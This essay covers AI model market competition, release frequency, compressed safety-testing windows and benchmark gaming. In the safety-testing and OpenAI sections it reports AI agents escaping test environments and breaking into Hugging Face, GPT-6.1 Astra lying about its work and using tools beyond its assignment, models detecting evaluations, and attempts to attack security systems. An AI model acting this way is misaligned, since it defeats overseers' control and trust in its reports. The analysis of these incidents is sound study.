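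Capability-sensitivity also seems to have fallen, from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards. The same one-unit lead therefore multiplied a version's share by 24 in the earlier period but by only 13 in the later one. Zhang and colleagues regard the change as real and suggest that traffic has become concentrated on a few frontier models of similar quality. However, the difference is smaller than its margin of error, so it may be partly or wholly due to chance.

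### The share-loss formula

From the demand equation one can work out how fast a version loses share when it stays the same and everything else improves. Leaving price aside, its share is its own term, e^(θk_i), divided by the sum of the same terms for all the models on offer. If the others gain g units of capability a year, each of their terms grows at a rate of θg. They make up 1 − s_i of the total, so the total grows at θ(1 − s_i)g and the version's share shrinks at the same rate:

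loss of share = θ × (1 − s_i) × g

The result for a typical frontier version on OpenRouter is a loss of 2.78 log points of share a year, or 0.053 a week. A loss of x log points leaves a fraction e^(−x) of the share. The accounting method in the previous part of the paper gives 2.56 a year without using θ or g.

Buyers influence only the first factor, θ. The growth rate g depends on rivals' research, and it has risen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capability index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. By the formula, versions would then have lost share almost twice as fast even if buyers had not changed their habits.

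Applying the formula to different kinds of work is a more demanding test. OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, and Zhang and colleagues estimated θ and g separately for each. The table gives the estimates for eight of these uses.

| Use | Share of tokens | Sensitivity θ | Growth g (units a year) | Predicted weekly loss | Measured weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 3.03 | 1.04 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
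| Technology | 21.7% | 2.06 | 1.08 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Science | 10.3% | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.039 | 0.047 |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 2.23 | 0.92 | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 2.20 | 1.09 | 0.045 | 0.037 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 1.51 | 0.95 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Translation | 0.9% | 1.83 | 0.94 | 0.032 | none |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.011 | 0.019 |

The formula is accurate on average, with a median ratio of measured to predicted loss of 1.02 across all twelve uses, but it is less accurate for individual uses. In programming, which matters most for revenue, versions lose share over a third faster than predicted. In translation, the formula predicts a loss of about 3% of a version's share a week, but versions lose none. Translation customers adopt new models so slowly that a version is still gaining users for much of its first year, which hides any later decline. In 2026, versions more than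 a year old handled 12% of translation tokens but only 0.2% of programming tokens.

The good average fit also depends on the data used for θ. The figures in the table come from April 2024 to May 2025, when the records listed every model. With data up to October 2026, sensitivity in programming is only 1.93, and the predicted loss would be about 0.038 a week, less than half of what the researchers measured. They prefer the earlier figures because the later records list only the 50 largest models in each use, which biases the estimate downwards. That is a good reason, but relying on the earlier data leaves the formula less well tested on the current market.

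### What a four-week delay costs

The following calculation is an illustration that Zhang and colleagues do not make. Suppose a developer has finished a programming model and holds it back for four more weeks of testing while its rivals keep improving. With the sensitivity and growth in the table, and a share of about 2.5%, the formula gives

3.03 × (1 − 0.025) × 1.04 / 52 ≈ 0.059 a week

Over four weeks that comes to 0.236, and e^(−0.236) is 0.79, so the version starts with about 21% less share than it would have had four weeks earlier. At the measured rate of 0.081 a week, it starts with about 28% less.

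The penalty need not last. In the formula, a version's share on any day depends only on what else is on sale that day, so six months later the delayed model would have the same share as if it had come out on time. The developer loses the first four weeks of sales, when the share would be highest. Because the share shrinks at a steady rate, those weeks account for 21% of all the share the version would ever collect.

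The loss is smaller in money because later weeks bring in more revenue as the market grows. If the market grows as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has, the first four weeks bring in about 11% to 14% of the version's lifetime revenue at the formula's rate. The developer would also keep earning revenue from its previous model during the delay. But real buyers take time to switch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it takes about five and a half weeks for half of any adjustment to happen, so a late start probably leaves the new model behind for some time.

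A developer that delays a release loses far less share if its competitors delay too. Across all uses, the formula implies that a typical frontier version loses about 19% of its share if its developer alone waits four weeks. If all the closed-model companies waited together, each would lose only about 4%, to free and open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The 4% is rough, because the study's outside category also contains many models that nobody has benchmarked. Buyers who left would also have to accept a weaker model. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

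A developer also keeps its position much better than any one of its versions does. When a release puts a company ahead of the other leading developers, its lead shrinks by only about 40% to 50% over the following year, because it keeps improving too. Anthropic had the highest weekly revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, even as newer versions of its models replaced older ones. In the wider market, the lead has changed hands faster. *AI's endless game of thrones* (Axios, 2026) describes OpenAI as dominant until the autumn of 2025, then Google as the company to beat, and Anthropic as ahead of OpenAI in business revenue by spring. It attributes Anthropic's rise to the popularity of its coding tool, so leaderboard position was at most part of the reason.

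### When it pays to release

If being late is so expensive, developers might be expected to release every small improvement at once. Zhang and colleagues explain why they do not. Suppose a company's research improves steadily at rate g, while the model it sells stays fixed until the next release. Each release has a fixed cost F, which includes evaluation, safety work and setting up servers. The company releases when its unreleased model has become better than the current one by an amount Δ that satisfies

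g × G′(Δ) = r × [G(Δ) − rF]

G(Δ) is the extra profit per year from releasing the better model, G′(Δ) is how quickly that profit rises with further improvement, and r is the interest rate. The left side is the benefit of waiting, which is having a better model to sell later. The right side is the cost of waiting, which is the return on profit the company could already be earning. A tiny improvement wins few customers, so at first the company gains by waiting. Eventually further improvement adds less and less profit, and the company releases the model.

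A higher F lowers the right side, so the company waits longer between releases and makes a bigger jump with each one. So the formula predicts fewer releases if evaluation and safety work become more expensive.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated two competing developers that decide each month whether to release. When a release cost 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, each company released four times a year. At 4%, each released about once every eight months. The simulation produced no stable pattern for costs between 1% and 3%, so the results show only roughly how cost affects release frequency.

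The simulation also gives a rough estimate of how much competition speeds up releases. At a cost of 0.6%, two companies trying to take each other's customers release four times a year, but they would release three times if they cooperated to maximise their joint profit. At a cost of 4%, competition makes less difference, raising the rate from 1.3 releases a year to 1.5.

Testing in this model costs money but takes no time, so a company can sell its latest research the same month it decides to release, however thorough its tests. In reality, an AI model that spends four weeks in testing is four weeks behind the company's own research when it goes on sale. A company can reduce the yearly cost of expensive tests by releasing less often, but slow tests delay every release unless the company shortens them or runs them during training. The release condition therefore leaves out the pressure that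 this delay creates.

Zhang and colleagues vary the cost of a release in their simulation but keep capability-sensitivity fixed, so they do not show that developers would release less often if buyers cared less about having the best model. That seems likely, since a small lead would then win fewer customers, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

### Whether faster releases would be better

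Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers invest too little in capability. When a company decides how much to spend on an improvement, it ignores two effects: the profit that rivals lose to it, which is no gain to society, and the benefit that customers receive beyond what they pay. In the main estimate, the first is 74% as large as the second, so society would gain from more investment. In the simulation, a planner who wanted the best overall result would also release more often than the competing companies do.

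But the planner counts only the companies' profits, the customers' benefit and the costs of computing and releasing models, not the risks to anyone else. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital's losses are left out unless it is a customer. By the study's figures, the conclusion would reverse if harm to outsiders exceeded about a quarter of the customers' extra benefit.

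The model counts safety work only as part of the cost of a release and assigns it no benefit, so less safety work is always better in the model. The result is useful for judging whether competition wastes money on duplicated effort, which is what Zhang and colleagues set out to study, but it gives no guidance on how long a developer should test.

### How release intervals have changed

Counts of releases differ widely because people count different things. In the autumn of 2026, LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker* listed 32 OpenAI releases in 180 days, or about one every six days, but it includes every small and specialised variant. The best count of major models is in *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), which lists 67 flagship releases by seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026, with dates checked against company announcements.

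| Average days between flagship releases | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven developers together | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |

The top row overstates how much any one company has sped up, because more companies are now competing. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six developers with a model scoring above 50 on its index, whereas for most of the period since late 2022, only one or two were at the frontier. But Anthropic and OpenAI have each cut the interval between their own releases by about two thirds or more in two years.

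Not all developers have sped up their releases. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), which leaves out minor updates, found that Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled by June 2026. DeepSeek kept a steady pace, and Google's rate was flat until a burst in the spring. In Segreto's data, Google's average interval between releases grew longer in 2026. Both counts are out of date in showing no frontier model from Meta since April 2025. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark as released on 8 April 2026, which still leaves a gap of a year.

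The gaps between releases have not shortened steadily, even at the two fastest companies. According to Epoch AI's release dates, the gaps between Anthropic's top models from Claude Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 were 73, 70, 42 and 12 days. OpenAI's gaps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 were 98, 28, 84 and 49 days, excluding a specialised coding model. In the autumn of 2026, both companies' top models came two to three months apart, while Google, which had been slower in the first half of the year, sped up with its Gemini 4 models.

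Many of these releases did not set a new record. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) takes its headline from the Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker, which covers ten developers. It also cites Temperature2, which tracks models that took first place on benchmarks. The average gap between records, taken over five records at a time, fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. The broadest monthly count, LMMarketCap's *Model Release Velocity*, also varies widely, with 36 releases in April 2026, 13 in May, 59 in September and 34 in October.

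Models do not hold first place for long. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed in first place for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. Tunguz puts the average at 41 days. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score, even one within the margin of error, so some of these changes are too small to mean much.

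The dates do not show that buyers caused the acceleration. Segreto argues that a developer that slows down loses its API revenue within a quarter, but gives no sales figures. He also says that companies used to save their improvements for one large annual release and now sell them in smaller steps, a change they can make only once. SwiftAlerts lists other possible causes, including more funding, better management and developers' use of their own AI tools to build the next model. Google, Meta and DeepSeek sell to many of the same customers as Anthropic and OpenAI but did not speed up in the same way, so demand from buyers cannot be the whole explanation. The intervals between releases at Anthropic and OpenAI also kept shrinking after May 2025, when capability-sensitivity on OpenRouter had, if anything, fallen. The faster pace since then probably owes more to quicker research and a larger number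 of strong rivals than to buyers becoming keener on the best model.

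## What a fast release cycle does to safety testing

A developer can release models frequently without shortening its tests. For example, it could release a model every two months and test each one for six months by keeping three in testing at a time. But every model it sold would then be six months behind its own research, and even a four-week delay could reduce a new programming model's initial market share by about a fifth. The effect of fast releases on testing therefore depends on how much of the testing developers can speed up without doing it worse, and on what they do about the testing they can't.

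### Which tests need calendar time

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. It separates automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, from "deep dives". Each automated test has a preset threshold score that suggests the model may be dangerously capable in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research. In a deep dive, human experts try to get dangerous help from the model, or outside evaluators and laboratories study it.

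Automated tests are fast because a developer can run thousands of questions at once, and doubling the number of computers roughly halves the time. Most other testing is harder to speed up.

| Part of testing | What takes the time | Do more computers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | Running and grading the questions | Yes, almost in proportion |
| Long agent tasks | Each step has to wait for the one before; people may then read the records | Partly: more tasks run at once, but none finishes sooner |
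| Expert probing | Specialists learn how the model behaves and invent new attacks | Little |
| Laboratory studies | People carry out physical experiments | No |
| Outside review | The two sides agree on access and security before the work starts | Little |
| Fixing and retesting | A repair can cause new faults, so earlier tests need repeating | Partly |

Fixing a fault and retesting can take the longest, because the developer has to repeat the earlier tests. Suppose automated tests take two days, expert probing takes ten and a repair takes seven. If the experts find a serious fault and the developer repeats all the tests after the repair, the total is 31 days. Even if the automated tests took no time, the total would still be 27 days.

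Testers also need time to write new tests when a model reaches the top score on the old ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then built a new version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Harder tests can also be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a cybersecurity benchmark based on unpublished flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

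### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. They were considering a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, not a series of product releases.

In their model, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins safely if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

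Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team stays behind as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for a rival to overtake it, so it sets its safety level s at Δ/e (its lead divided by the enmity), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. The leader gives up safety even though it is ahead, because a close rival could otherwise pass it by taking more risk.

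Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. One reason is that the best two teams are usually closer together when there are more teams. If capabilities fall at random within some range, the gap between the best two is on average a third of the range with two teams and a seventh with six. Artificial Analysis counted six developers near the frontier in July 2026. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team has less reason to cut precautions if it doesn't know that a rival is close behind. Developers can learn some of this from leaderboards, but only about models their rivals have already shown to testers.

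As in the model, developers in today's market are close together, can see one another's results and lose time by running slow tests. But the model treats the race as one event with a single winner. In practice, a developer that is late with one version loses some sales and competes again two months later, so it has much less reason to take an extreme risk on any one release. It may instead make small cuts to testing every time.

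The assumption that only the winner's safety matters is also doubtful. People can misuse any model on sale, so a model ranked fifth could do the most harm if it had the weakest safeguards. In the race model, a careless team suffers no more than its rivals, whereas real developers can face lawsuits and lose customers. California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped from testing environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The race model explains well why competition lowers safety, but its percentages are not estimates for any real release.

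### How long testers have had

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the newspaper's comparison with GPT-4, which testers had for six months before its release in 2023. Some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described smaller testing budgets.

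Eight sources are enough to take the report seriously, but the comparison probably exaggerates the change. GPT-4 was a large new model, and OpenAI had little experience of testing anything like it. Many later releases improved an existing model, so testers could reuse earlier work. But more capable models can do more harm, and one tester argued that OpenAI should be getting more cautious for that reason.

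OpenAI replied that it relied on automated tools and on tests of nearly finished models. Testing a model before it is finished is a sensible way to save time, but the released version may behave differently from the one tested.

Axios reported in July 2026 that outside evaluators faced similar constraints. Some said they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often had to share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, which they reached before finishing a thorough evaluation.

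Short testing windows and usage caps matter most when evaluators are looking for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. An evaluator who completes 300 runs without a problem can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 1%. After only 30 clean runs, the rate could still be almost 10%, which would be serious for an agent that a company uses thousands of times a day.

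Lawrence Chan, who used to work at the evaluator METR, told Axios that evaluators get short testing windows and limited access because developers grant access voluntarily. Evaluators have to stay on good terms with developers, so they can ask for another two weeks but can't insist.

These two reports are the main evidence that testing periods have shrunk, but most of the testers in them are anonymous and have an interest in getting more time. The Financial Times report was about OpenAI alone, and Axios doesn't say which developers shortened their testing periods, so neither report can show whether the developers that release most often test least. Neither traces the change to customers. Both suggest, however, that testing time fell while releases were getting more frequent, as the fourth link in the argument predicts.

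OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might be able to carry out very dangerous cyberattacks, and on 1 September that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. The 25 days between these announcements give a rough measure of the time available for safety testing. That is much longer than the testing described in 2025 and much shorter than GPT-4's six months. However, the 25 days also include work on safeguards, and OpenAI did not say how much of that time outside evaluators had.

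Access may be improving. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace, a procedure for disputes and rules about publication. It could solve the problem of the shared connection, but it is a pilot at one developer, and OpenAI still chooses whom to admit.

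### Whether automated tests can keep up

OpenAI gave a fuller reply to concerns about speed four days after the Financial Times report. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The company has therefore built more automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and its experts still do in-depth reviews to check that these tests measure the right things.

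If a new version is barely more capable than the last, the developer can reasonably rerun the old tests and keep most of the same safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows that the company covered one October 2026 release, GPT-6.1 Terra, in an addendum to GPT-6 Astra's system card.

The framework requires automated tests for every model it covers, and its weak point is that these tests largely decide whether anyone investigates further. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and can ask for a deep dive. If a model stays below the threshold scores, the group may recommend no further action. A fault that the automated tests miss could therefore reach customers without any expert having looked for it.

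Chan told Axios that models are also cheating more often and learning when someone is evaluating them, which makes it hard to predict how they will behave in ordinary use. OpenAI's framework lists deliberate underperformance on tests as a risk that needs more research. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

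OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a few days of internal evaluations, together with expert judgement, were enough to show that Astra might be dangerous. Finding out whether it was took more than three weeks. During that time, in expert-led work, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the user's computer. OpenAI also had to strengthen and test the model's safeguards, and faster benchmarks would have saved little of that time.

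### OpenAI's clause on weaker rivals

Competition can also affect the safeguards a developer requires for a model it knows is dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rivals with weaker protections to its framework. The clause covers models with "High" capability, which make an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and models with "Critical" capability, which could open a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

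If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

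The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve less when criminals can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI would then annoy customers by refusing some legitimate requests, without preventing many attacks. Critics of the clause include Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as Fortune (2025) reported.

OpenAI's clause allows weaker safeguards but not shorter tests, and OpenAI could not lower its safeguards to the level of the most careless developer. That developer could still influence how much protection OpenAI requires. If several companies adopted similar clauses, each could correctly decide that its own change added little risk, even though the changes together added a lot.

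Another passage in the framework may matter more in practice. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it always considers the risk already created by other companies' models, with no public announcement required. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore affect an ordinary release decision without OpenAI ever using the clause.

The clause still appears to be in force, although OpenAI is revising the framework. When OpenAI published a separate document on its legal obligations in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it promised to "evolve" the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) and reports by other journalists described this as a rewrite. The company's safety posts from 7 October to 9 November include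 no new version. None of its announcements about the revision mentions the clause, so OpenAI could keep, change or remove it.

### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI also provides the best evidence against a simple race to release. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

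Astra was not involved in the break-in, but its test results led OpenAI to pause any work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and designated Astra Critical on 1 September, its first model to reach that level. Fortune (2026) reported a week later that the company had begun releasing it.

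The delay seems to have improved the product. In tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

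OpenAI now also monitors its most capable models while they train and use tools, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them. The company said the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) warned that customers would have to wait longer for new agents.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is more directly relevant to buyers, because the model was a planned upgrade to one already on sale. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that drew on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The company had planned to release the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests, it was more deceptive about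 what it had and had not done. It also used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its assignment, without asking permission.

OpenAI gave up that release less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, and its next top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not arrive until November. It evidently thought the faults mattered more than a few weeks of extra sales. Already having a recent, capable model on the market would have made the decision easier. OpenAI also kept releasing smaller models that autumn.

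OpenAI had reasons beyond its test results to be careful. TechSpot points out that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action in the Senate if AI companies did not respond to the incidents. Sanders posted the warning on 10 August, so it may have influenced the wider slowdown OpenAI announced on 18 August, but it came too late to explain the 7 August decision about Astra. OpenAI was also following a framework it had written in advance, which calls for halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

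OpenAI did not fully follow its plan. In 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first, and the company seems to have released the model while still revising the framework.

Outsiders can see when a developer holds a model back, but not which faults hurried testing has missed. OpenAI's decisions are therefore strong evidence that it sometimes resists commercial pressure, but only weak evidence that its testing is usually long enough. They also came after a very public failure. The company has continued to accept delays since. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI also said that its stricter standards of evidence slow releases, according to the same report.

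OpenAI has also called for shared standards, which would bind its rivals too, on when developers should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). This is consistent with commercial incentives, since a developer that delays a release loses far fewer customers if its competitors wait too.

### Harm before release

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that the debate about testing before release focuses on the wrong moment. He wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reported. A capable model that pursues the wrong goals could already do damage while the developer is training or testing it. Apollo does this kind of testing, so it would benefit from earlier access.

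The Hugging Face break-in supports the argument, because the harm occurred during a safety test, before any customer could have used the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. An extra month of testing just before release would not have helped. eWeek noted that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents.

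Release is still the most important moment for other dangers. Criminals outside the company usually can't use a model before it goes on sale, and rare faults become much more likely to hurt someone when millions of people use it. Hobbhahn's point is stronger for models that act against their instructions than for models that help people who want to cause harm.

Developers could also save time by testing earlier. If outside evaluators studied a model throughout its training, they might need less time with the final version. They would still have to check that version, since late changes in training can alter a model's behaviour. OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction. Lehane writes that Astra had to pass an alignment test before more of the company's own staff could use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers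 should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing any reinforcement learning run. It calls a complete, evidence-based safety case a long-term aim. Such a rule would probably reduce the pressure to rush tests in the last weeks before a launch, but slow tests would then delay research, where developers also compete.

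## How developers fit models to the tests that buyers read

A developer short of time can shift effort from work that buyers never see to benchmark scores. Buyers use public benchmarks to draw up shortlists, so a few extra points can bring in customers even if the model is no more useful to them.

### Measured and unmeasured work

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Teachers paid by their students' test results, for example, may spend less time on everything the test leaves out.

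In a simple version of the model, a developer puts effort a into its benchmark score and effort b into reliability. It earns α for each unit of score. Buyers cannot see reliability before they buy, but the developer still gains β for each unit of it, perhaps because satisfied customers stay or because its staff care about it. The two kinds of effort together cost

C(a, b) = ½a² + ½b² + kab

The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks affect each other. If k is positive, they compete: work on one makes the other more expensive, because both need the same engineers, computers and weeks. The developer chooses a and b to make αa + βb − C as large as possible, which gives

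a = (α − kβ) / (1 − k²)  and  b = (β − kα) / (1 − k²)

Suppose k is 0.5 and β is 1. If α is also 1, the developer puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. If buyers start to care more about scores and α rises to 1.5, effort on the score doubles to 1.33 and effort on reliability halves to 0.33. At an α of 2, the developer does no work on reliability, even though it values reliability as much as before and has broken no rule.

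Holmstrom and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and their staff respond strongly to incentives. A bonus for the measured task can lose the employer more through neglected work than it gains. In the market for AI models, capability-sensitivity corresponds to α, but the habits of many buyers determine it rather than a single employer.

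Whether rewarding scores reduces effort on reliability depends on k. If k is zero, effort on reliability stays the same however much buyers reward scores. If it is negative, rewarding scores improves reliability too, which is plausible for much of AI research because a better-trained model usually scores higher and makes fewer mistakes. The two tasks are most likely to compete just before a release, when staff have to choose between raising a score and looking for rare faults. They also compete whenever a developer works on the score alone, which it can do in several ways.

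### Training on the test questions

Contamination means that a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers. It can happen without intent to cheat, because many benchmarks are public and developers train on text and code from all over the internet.

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of programming ability after OpenAI created it in August 2024. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it solves the problem if its own fix passes hidden tests. Anyone can read the original reports and fixes online.

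In February 2026 OpenAI stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for 15 turns per problem. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the bug report for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when GPT-5 gave it only the identification number. OpenAI did not count how many problems this applied to, so the results show that the leak affected three leading developers but not how much it raised their scores.

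Flaws in a benchmark make leaked answers more useful. OpenAI had engineers recheck 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests require a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the bug report. A programmer who fixes the bug correctly but picks another name fails, while a model whose training data included the original repair may produce the right name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible with the information given.

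The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model could pass none of them fairly, its highest fair score would be about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, close to that limit, so further gains could easily have come from leaked answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, the top score could not have exceeded about 70%, so models must have passed some of them. On some tasks, the hidden tests are so weak that an incomplete repair passes. On others, the model may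 have guessed or reproduced requirements that the instructions left out. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and has an interest in which ones people trust, but its evidence on SWE-bench Verified also counted against its own model.

Buyers have no reliable way to check for contamination themselves. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no detection method works consistently across different kinds of contamination and stages of training.

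A developer can also train on questions that resemble the test's without copying them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data from Arena, the vote-based leaderboard. They trained three copies of a small model, differing only in whether Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They compared each copy with one of Meta's Llama models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions with an AI judging the answers, and also tested each copy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

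| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on ArenaHard without improving its general knowledge. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result is weak evidence about Arena's own ranking. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure may not hold for a model trained on this kind of question. The training may also have made the model more useful to ordinary users, if they ask the same kinds of questions as Arena's visitors.

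Access to this data is uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that developers of closed models received about 61% of it. Recent data is especially useful because visitors repeat questions, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

### Favourable settings and the Llama 4 entry

The same model can get very different scores depending on how the tester runs it. CodeSOTA's *OpenAI Shifts to SWE-bench Pro* reports that a model scored 81% on SWE-bench Verified with an agent scaffold, the software that lets it run code and try again, and 69% without one. CodeSOTA is not an especially strong source, but even half that gap would equal the whole improvement in the top score over the six months before OpenAI dropped the test.

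Developers naturally advertise the setting that scores highest. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the site listed GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting in September 2026. A customer who pays for less effort gets a weaker product than the one ranked. Publishing the setting solves most of this problem if buyers notice it.

In April 2025, Meta entered a Llama 4 model on Arena under the name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, but released a different version to the public. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The word "Experimental" hinted at the difference, but a buyer who saw the ranking could reasonably have expected to download the same model.

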